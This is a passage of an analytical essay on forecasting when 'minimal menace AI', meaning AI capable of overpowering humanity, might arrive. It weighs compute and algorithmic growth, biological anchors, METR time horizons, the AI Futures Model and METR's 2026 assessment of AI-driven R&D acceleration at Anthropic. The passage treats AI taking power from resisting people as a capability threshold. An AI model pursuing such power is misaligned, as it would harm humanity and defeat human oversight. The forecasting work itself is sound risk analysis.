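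Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x a year, based on how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen among open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates near that figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates between 4x and 8x a year, using two families of Meta's LLaMA models to work out how much extra compute helps. If extra compute helps less than people think, better algorithms must explain more of the progress.

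At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports algorithmic progress of roughly 16x to 60x a year. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match them with far less compute without improving much on the best algorithms of the time.

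Anson Ho weighed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and estimated about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Ho called the evidence shoddy and said the guess might change from one day to the next. Some labs have better algorithms than others at any given time, but one of Ho's earlier papers assumed they were all equally good. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

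Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get most of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. But the large model has to exist already. Estimates of algorithmic progress that include gains from distillation are useful for predicting how soon a second developer could build minimal menace AI, but they tend to give too early a date for the first developer.

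A forecaster also has to measure need and supply in the same units. Suppose someone thinks minimal menace AI is as far beyond today's models as today's models are beyond GPT-4. If they come to believe that algorithms have improved faster than they thought, their estimate of supply growth rises, but so does their estimate of how many orders of magnitude separate GPT-4 from today's models, and therefore of how many are still needed. The two changes roughly cancel, so raising only the growth rate gives too early a date.

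### Whether algorithmic gains depend on scale

Multiplying 5x for compute by 3x or 10x for algorithms assumes that the two are independent, which is probably at least partly wrong.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than 2x each. Together they accounted for less than 10x, and adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100x.

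The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more at larger scale. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that the long-run trend among notable models had reached by 2023, which is less than the largest models used, and could explain a gain of 3,360x. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

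On this account, much of the measured "algorithmic progress" came from developers applying a couple of old ideas at ever larger scale. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising as models grow, even if nobody invents anything, while there can be almost no progress relative to an early transformer over the same period.

The experiments were small, though, with models of at most 29 million parameters. Ho points out that the estimates for 2023 extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. He also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that scale makes no difference, but only because there wasn't enough data to test this.

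Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, and treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past efficiency gains are a poor guide to future ones. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly.

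### When the growth has to slow

Training compute can't grow 5x a year indefinitely, because chip production is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the largest training run's share of new chips roughly doubles each year. At that rate, a 2% share would reach 64% in five years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's supply, total chip production will limit their growth. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would take dramatic changes in the economy.

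Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4x a year and will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then reach the production limit sooner.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the largest runs could grow another 10,000x before they met limits such as the supply of electricity. At 5x a year, that growth would last from March 2025 until about the end of 2030. Todd likewise expects that compute and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Forethought assumed that algorithms would add a further 1,000x over the same decade, so effective compute would grow ten-million-fold,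 an average of 5x a year, or about half the earlier rate.

The slowdown in effective compute growth depends on how much algorithmic progress comes from scale, which is disputed. If spending stops growing, only better chips add to training compute, which then grows 1.49x a year, or 0.17 OOM. If algorithms still improve 3x a year, effective compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year. But if all the algorithmic gains come from scale, they slow along with compute. When compute grew 4x a year and algorithms improved 3x, each OOM of compute brought about 0.8 OOM of algorithmic gain. At that ratio, 0.17 OOM of compute brings another 0.14 OOM from algorithms, and effective compute grows by only 0.31 OOM a year.

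A good deal of the probability should therefore fall before the slowdown. If minimal menace AI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, the hazard rate should drop, unless AI is by then speeding up its own development in some other way.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that minimal menace AI needs 4 OOM more effective compute than today's largest runs, or ten thousand times as much. If their uncertainty is normally distributed on a log scale with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, they give about a two-thirds chance that it needs between ten and ten million times as much as today's largest runs.

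The estimate assumes that training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, both towards the low end of the measured ranges. Together, these make effective compute grow 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOM).

About 9% of the normal distribution lies below zero, which would mean developers already have more than the system needs. The system would then already exist, so the forecaster removes this 9% and scales up the rest to total 100%. After five years supply has grown by 5.4 OOM, and 68% of the original distribution lies below that. Subtracting 9 from both 68 and 100 gives 59 out of 91, or a 65% chance that supply meets the need within five years.

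The last column shows the results if growth falls to 0.5 OOM per year after year 4, about midway between the two slowdowns calculated above.

| Years from now | Growth in supply at a steady rate | Probability of arrival, steady growth | Probability of arrival, slower growth after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 OOM | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.2 OOM | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.2 OOM | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.3 OOM | 50% | 50% |
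| 5 | 5.4 OOM | 65% | 57% |
| 7 | 7.6 OOM | 87% | 70% |
| 10 | 10.8 OOM | 99% | 85% |

The median is about 4 years whether or not growth slows, because the slowdown starts just as the probability reaches 50%. But the probability of it taking more than ten years is 15% if growth slows, compared with 1% if growth stays steady.

Removing the whole 9% assumes that minimal menace AI definitely doesn't exist yet. For someone who thinks there is a 4% chance that it already does, the figure for year 5 becomes 4% plus 96% of 65%, or 66%. The correction is larger in the early years, raising the figure for year 1 from 8% to 12%.

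The 99% is hard to believe because the calculation treats compute as the only obstacle, an assumption the table doesn't show. Developers also need training data, suitable practice environments and time to fix whatever doesn't work. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that no amount of compute will be enough with anything like current methods, every probability in the table shrinks by a fifth. Steady growth then gives 52% by year 5 and 79% by year 10, and the median moves to nearly 5 years. The example also assumes that neither governments nor labs choose to slow down.

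### Whether anyone can know the need

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the method is unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know almost nothing about the third, and Yudkowsky argues that this alone ruins the prediction.

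Yudkowsky's main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI. He also compares the anchors to predicting AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about the power a brain uses. We can see that this prediction is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks that if we knew how brains and AGI use computation, comparing the two would look just as silly.

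Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's approach but concedes that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated. Once someone can afford that training, they can use it or find a cheaper method, so its cost is a soft upper limit on the cost of building transformative AI. Karnofsky used the anchors to set limits on reasonable opinion. He put at least 10% on transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and he had trouble seeing how anyone could justify less than 25% by 2060.

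Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The brute-force route sets an upper limit only if it would work at all, and he suspected that existing designs, scaled up, would stall at about the level of GPT-4. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called it "tentative and probably true" that something close to those designs would be enough, given decades of further innovation. The evidence so far favors Karnofsky, since models descended from those designs have gone far beyond GPT-4. However, reinforcement learning has contributed a lot to that progress, and Yudkowsky's guess was about the GPT recipe as it stood.

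Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, and current forecasts are much closer to his view. Alexander argues that Cotra's anchors didn't cause her later date, because the very high and very low ones cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor would have barely changed the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) finds this unconvincing. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right thing, but more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms. The essay argues that a process that produces such a number should make people suspicious of its other numbers.

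David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had guessed that AI using 2020 algorithms would need about 2.5 orders of magnitude more computation than the brain to do the same work. Most of her reference points were comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have little to do with the state of AI algorithms, so she would have reached about the same figure 20 years earlier or later, even though algorithms improve enormously in that time.

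The objection is right about the anchors, and the 4 OOM in the worked example is no better founded. But the faster supply grows, the less an error in the estimated need changes the forecast. If the best guess for the need is 6 OOM instead of 4, a hundredfold difference, the median moves from 4.0 years to 5.6. If supply grew by 0.5 OOM a year, the same error would delay the median by about three and a half years. This is probably why Cotra's growth rates mattered so much more than her assumptions about worms.

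A forecaster who takes Yudkowsky seriously should also widen the distribution. With a standard deviation of 6 OOM instead of 3, the chance of arrival by year 5 falls from 65% to 45%, and the median moves to 5.5 years. But a quarter of that distribution lies below zero, so the result depends heavily on how the forecaster removes that part. Finding other evidence about how much compute is needed would be better. Kokotajlo kept the structure of Cotra's model and replaced the anchors with his own estimates, and the AI Futures Project's current model ties effective compute to measured abilities.

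### General ability and menace

All of these methods estimate the compute needed for AGI or transformative AI. Minimal menace AI could need less, because it can be bad at tasks that don't help it gain power. It could also need more, because it has to outperform people who are trying to stop it.

Two models with the same effective compute can also have very different skills if one developer trains mainly on mathematics and code and another on negotiation and long projects. Efficiency gains are mostly measured on text prediction and benchmarks, which researchers can optimise directly. Progress on long-term planning against opponents may well be slower because such planning is harder to optimise directly, which is also why Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI.

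Where the danger depends on the number of copies, it requires compute to run them as well as compute for training. Forethought estimates that the number of AIs of a given ability that the world can run is growing about 25x a year, because the hardware for running them grows 2.5x a year and efficiency improves 10x a year. At that rate, a population grows from 300,000 copies to 300 million in a little over two years, even if no model becomes more capable.

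The need can also fall because the world changes. Yudkowsky's half-serious "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. He meant that even if such a law were true, it couldn't date the catastrophe, because nobody knows the current minimum. But if companies put AI in charge of enough factories and computer networks to lower the need by 0.1 OOM a year, the effect is the same as supply growing 0.1 OOM a year faster, and the median in the worked example falls from 4.0 years to 3.7.

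A forecaster can start from a distribution for AGI and add a separate one for the difference between AGI and menace. Suppose the forecaster thinks AGI needs 4 OOM more compute, with a standard deviation of 3, and menace needs half an OOM less than AGI, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two uncertainties are independent, menace needs 3.5 OOM more compute, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The median is again about 3.7 years, and the chance of arrival within two years rises from 20% to 23%. The adjustment is small because the forecaster is far less sure about the compute needed for AGI than about the difference.

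## Estimating the date from measured AI abilities and research speed-up

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems can do now and how fast they are improving, then estimate when they will be able to overpower humanity. Nobody has a good measure of how close AI is to that ability, so the most detailed forecasts track progress in software engineering and AI research instead. Researchers can test those skills fairly well, and AI that automates AI research might soon develop whatever abilities are still missing.

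### Time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the tasks take skilled people. METR, which devised the measure, usually uses a success rate of 50%. Its tasks, mostly in software and research, take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. METR times professionals doing the tasks, but only estimates the time for some, including most of the longest. AI systems then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

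For example, a model that completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can safely hand over their two-hour tasks, since the model would fail half of them.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months, or 3.3x a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly 10x a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

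The faster pace may not last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a likely cause of the faster pace was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

### From a doubling time to a date

A forecaster turns the required horizon into a date by calculating how many doublings it is from the present horizon, then multiplying by the doubling time.

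Suppose the best AI in December 2026 has a horizon of 16 working hours. We have to assume this starting figure because METR couldn't establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities in June. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the starting horizon, so reaching a one-month horizon would take 3.4 doublings. At 3.5 months per doubling, this would take just under a year.

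| Horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | 3.5 months for the first doubling, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | November 2028 | November 2027 | October 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | December 2030 | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| 100 working years | November 2034 | November 2030 | February 2029 |

An error in the starting horizon matters little. If the true figure is 32 hours, every date in the middle column moves 3.5 months earlier. The required horizon matters far more and is much less certain. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years, at an 80% success rate.

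The last column represents "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The argument for it is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. In the table, the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take 35 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029.

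The physicist who writes as titotal attacked this assumption in a 2025 critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. With a curve like this, the date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shorten. That date is the same whether the starting horizon is 16 seconds or 16 hours, so the measured horizon, which was supposed to ground the forecast, hardly affects it. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that the forecasters had given little reason for choosing it.

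The argument from infinity doesn't really answer this, because it shows only that the curve must bend at some point, not that it is bending now or that each doubling should take 10% less time. The AI Futures Project still prefers a superexponential curve, though it lets users of its newer model choose an exponential or slower one. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the newer model, also acknowledges other faults in the old one. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI fully automated coding.

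The choice of curve still makes a large difference. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing how quickly doubling times were assumed to shorten could move the newer model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, switching to a steady exponential delayed the date by five years, to 2034, but a doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030.

### Dating the Automated Coder

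The AI Futures Model predicts when the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI will arrive. An AI qualifies as an AC if, working alone today, it would be as productive as all of a leading AI project's human coders working without AI. A SAR must also match the best human researcher at deciding what to investigate.

The model first needs an estimate of how much effective compute an AC requires. This estimate originally came from time horizons, but Lifland and colleagues now prefer to base it on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

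They also describe a simpler version that predicts a date directly. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the forecaster extrapolates uplift minus one. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

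The present uplift is disputed. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April, the average answer was 4x. Assuming 1.2x instead of 2x moves the forecast for the Automated Coder to May 2029, and assuming 4x moves it to September 2027.

There are good reasons to doubt the staff's answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. But if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, their answers still give the right doubling time. Kokotajlo relied on the answers partly for that reason, but chose a longer doubling time than they implied.

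Another way to estimate the date of the milestone is to extrapolate AI revenue, assuming customers will pay for AI roughly in proportion to the work it can do. In late 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing around 4.1x annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the output of the world economy, by the end of 2031.

Revenue growth has since sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts it at 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in 2026, partly because Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI and makes up a rising share of the total. At 8x a year, going from $20 billion to $100 trillion takes about four years instead of six. But every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off well before that point, and it isn't clear how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

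Lifland and colleagues were surprised that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates for AC. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because uplift and revenue don't depend on what a 100-year task would look like. But something that affects all three, such as a general slowdown in AI progress, could still make the forecast wrong.

### How automation speeds up research

Once the model has a requirement, it projects effective compute forward, allowing for AI to speed up AI research. The effect is much smaller than the uplift to each researcher, as a simplified example shows.

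Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, but they still have to test their ideas on a limited number of computers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour multiplies the rate of software progress by the square root of two, or about 1.4. Effective compute also grows through larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up. If those runs normally provide half of the growth, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast as before. The speed-up then tends to fade unless AI keeps improving, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

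Automating coding therefore isn't enough for very fast progress. The model also includes "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick useful experiments and learn from the results. It estimates how quickly AI's taste will improve from how fast AI has gone from typical to top human performance on other measures. In the model, AI counts as a SAR once its taste matches that of the best human researcher.

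It then predicts when TED-AI will arrive by converting skill at AI research into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project calls very rough. This is a problem for a minimal menace forecast because TED-AI is the closest of the three milestones to the threshold and has the least data.

Most of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters give each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the resulting dates, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 runs reach SAR by the end of 2028, the model's estimated chance of SAR by then is 30%. Some inputs are correlated, because if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste too. Runs in which AC arrives early therefore tend to reach SAR soon afterwards.

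The forecasters then adjust the results for whatever they think the model omits. In December 2025, for instance, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. These were the adjusted forecasts for AC in August 2026, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
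|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three largely agree about how soon AC could arrive but disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't arrive soon. Lifland's 90th percentile is 40 years later than Kokotajlo's.

The full model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives the results. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) uses a version with eight. This version leaves out time horizon and research taste and tracks one quantity, *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they get through research 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or 2x when AI does half the tasks and 100x when it does 99%.

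The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, a range based largely on educated guesses. The median date for 99% automation was 2032. After trying other variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it. Kwa's assumptions were deliberately cautious, so this is decent evidence that forecasts of the early 2030s don't depend on the superexponential curve, but it doesn't support forecasts of 2027.

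### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of that support comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

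Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x.

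*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. These models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed, as someone who saw only the public models could.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the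 next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. He may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

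Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. If software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and only software has sped up, software must now be improving three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4x to 9x, which she raises to about 10x because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

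The match with the staff's answers is encouraging, but it depends heavily on how much labour matters. Kwa's simpler model gives labour at most 35% of the weight and compute the rest. Even at 35%, tripling software progress through labour alone would take an uplift of about 23x, nearly twice what staff report. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or something else has sped up the research.

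Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the missing factor is the compute researchers use for experiments, which is separate from the training compute METR ruled out. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula that weights labour at 55% and experiment compute at 45%. If both triple, software progress triples, but labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

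The source of the speed-up affects the forecast even though it leaves the twofold pace unchanged. AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but experiment compute depends on the world's chip supply, and companies can't keep increasing their share of that forever. The more of the acceleration that came from experiment compute, the less reason a forecaster has to assume that faster progress will lead to still faster progress.

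### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's assessment by estimating that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x to AI gives about the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

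They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
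| Use Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives the earlier date when each input is a single value, and the later date when it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software, without more chips.

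Several of these methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The methods also aren't independent. Most rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, so an error in one of those sources would affect several rows of the table.

The February 2027 date is the least robust. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every run that didn't match the estimated speed-up and taking the median of the rest. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, which implies slower growth since then, the date moved later.

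Filtering also treats the 1.7x speed-up as exact. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of a model's runs are fast enough to match it, and that METR would report about this much acceleration 60% of the time in a fast world and 10% of the time in a slower one. The report would then raise the probability of a fast world from 4% to 20%, while discarding the slower runs would raise it to 100%. The low starting probability may just mean that the original model was wrong, as Lifland and colleagues believe. But a forecaster who thinks the true speed-up could be 1.3x should give the slower runs less weight instead of discarding them.

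The group used these results in forecasting that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI is probably somewhat above the minimal menace threshold, so anyone who accepts that range should consider minimal menace AI at least about as likely to arrive before 2028.

Mowshowitz thinks SAR is slightly less likely than not in 2027, and he warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Still, if nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

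### Google DeepMind's different result

Anthropic's experience may not be typical. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

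A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab may have changed quickly, or he may have been describing an effect too small or too recent to show up in the October figures. A general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, so DeepMind's October finding still counts against a large speed-up across the industry.

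This evidence counts less against an early arrival date, because that date depends on the fastest developer. The 88% figure doesn't rule out a large speed-up, since someone who spends two minutes guiding an AI through a day's work has still contributed to it. DeepMind's experience does show that a company can have AI write most of its code without its research getting measurably faster, so forecasters shouldn't infer much from the share of code that AI writes.

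### Tidy tasks and open-ended ones

METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and the tasks it uses to measure time horizons are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, require little background knowledge and mostly have answers a computer can check. A project lasting several months usually involves other people and changing goals, and there is usually no agreed way to tell whether it is going well. Companies can also train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so scores on such tasks may rise faster than general ability.

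Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also argue that people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects. Slow adaptation is a reason to expect the economy to change later, but it tells us less about when a dangerous capability will first exist.

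The chasm is directly relevant to minimal menace because taking power from people who are resisting is an extremely open-ended task. Coding uplift partly avoids this problem because it concerns engineers' real work, including the untidy parts. Faster progress on checkable tasks could also help researchers find ways to train skills that are harder to check. But research taste is one of those skills, so the chasm could delay both SAR and what comes after it.

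A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how far the necessary skills lag behind coding. Time horizons differ between fields, and METR once found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. If some skill needed to take power has a horizon 100 times shorter than coding, and both horizons double every 3.5 months, that skill will reach any given level about 23 months after coding does.

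If the horizon for the open-ended skill doubles only every 7 months, the gap widens. After two years, that horizon would be more than 1,000 times shorter than the coding horizon. An Automated Coder could then arrive many years before minimal menace AI, unless automated research closed the gap.

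## Adding the time between automated research and catastrophic capability

Most forecasts stop at a milestone such as SAR. To get a date for minimal menace AI, a forecaster has to add the time between that milestone and minimal menace AI. Nobody knows how long automated research would take to close that gap. It might take months or decades, so the interval needs its own probability distribution.

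### Adding two uncertain times

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI research will become fully automated in 2027, 2029 or 2033, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. They also think minimal menace AI will follow one, three or eight years later, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If the length of the interval doesn't depend on when it starts, the probability of each combination is the product of the two probabilities. For example, automation in 2027 followed by a one-year interval has a probability of 30% × 40%, or 12%.

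| Automation | 1-year interval | 3-year interval | 8-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 (12%) | 2030 (10.5%) | 2035 (7.5%) |
| 2029 | 2030 (16%) | 2032 (14%) | 2037 (10%) |
| 2033 | 2034 (12%) | 2036 (10.5%) | 2041 (7.5%) |

Adding up the cells in date order gives a cumulative distribution with a median of 2032, a 12% chance of arrival by 2028, and a 7.5% chance of arrival after 2037.

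That happens to equal the median automation date plus the median interval, but medians don't generally add. Suppose each of two independent stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median total is 11 years rather than the two years you get by adding the medians.

The same problem arises when someone estimates an interval by subtracting one published median from another. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says his median dates for AC and TED-AI are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. Subtracting the dates would therefore give an interval more than twice as long as his median.

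### When the interval is zero or negative

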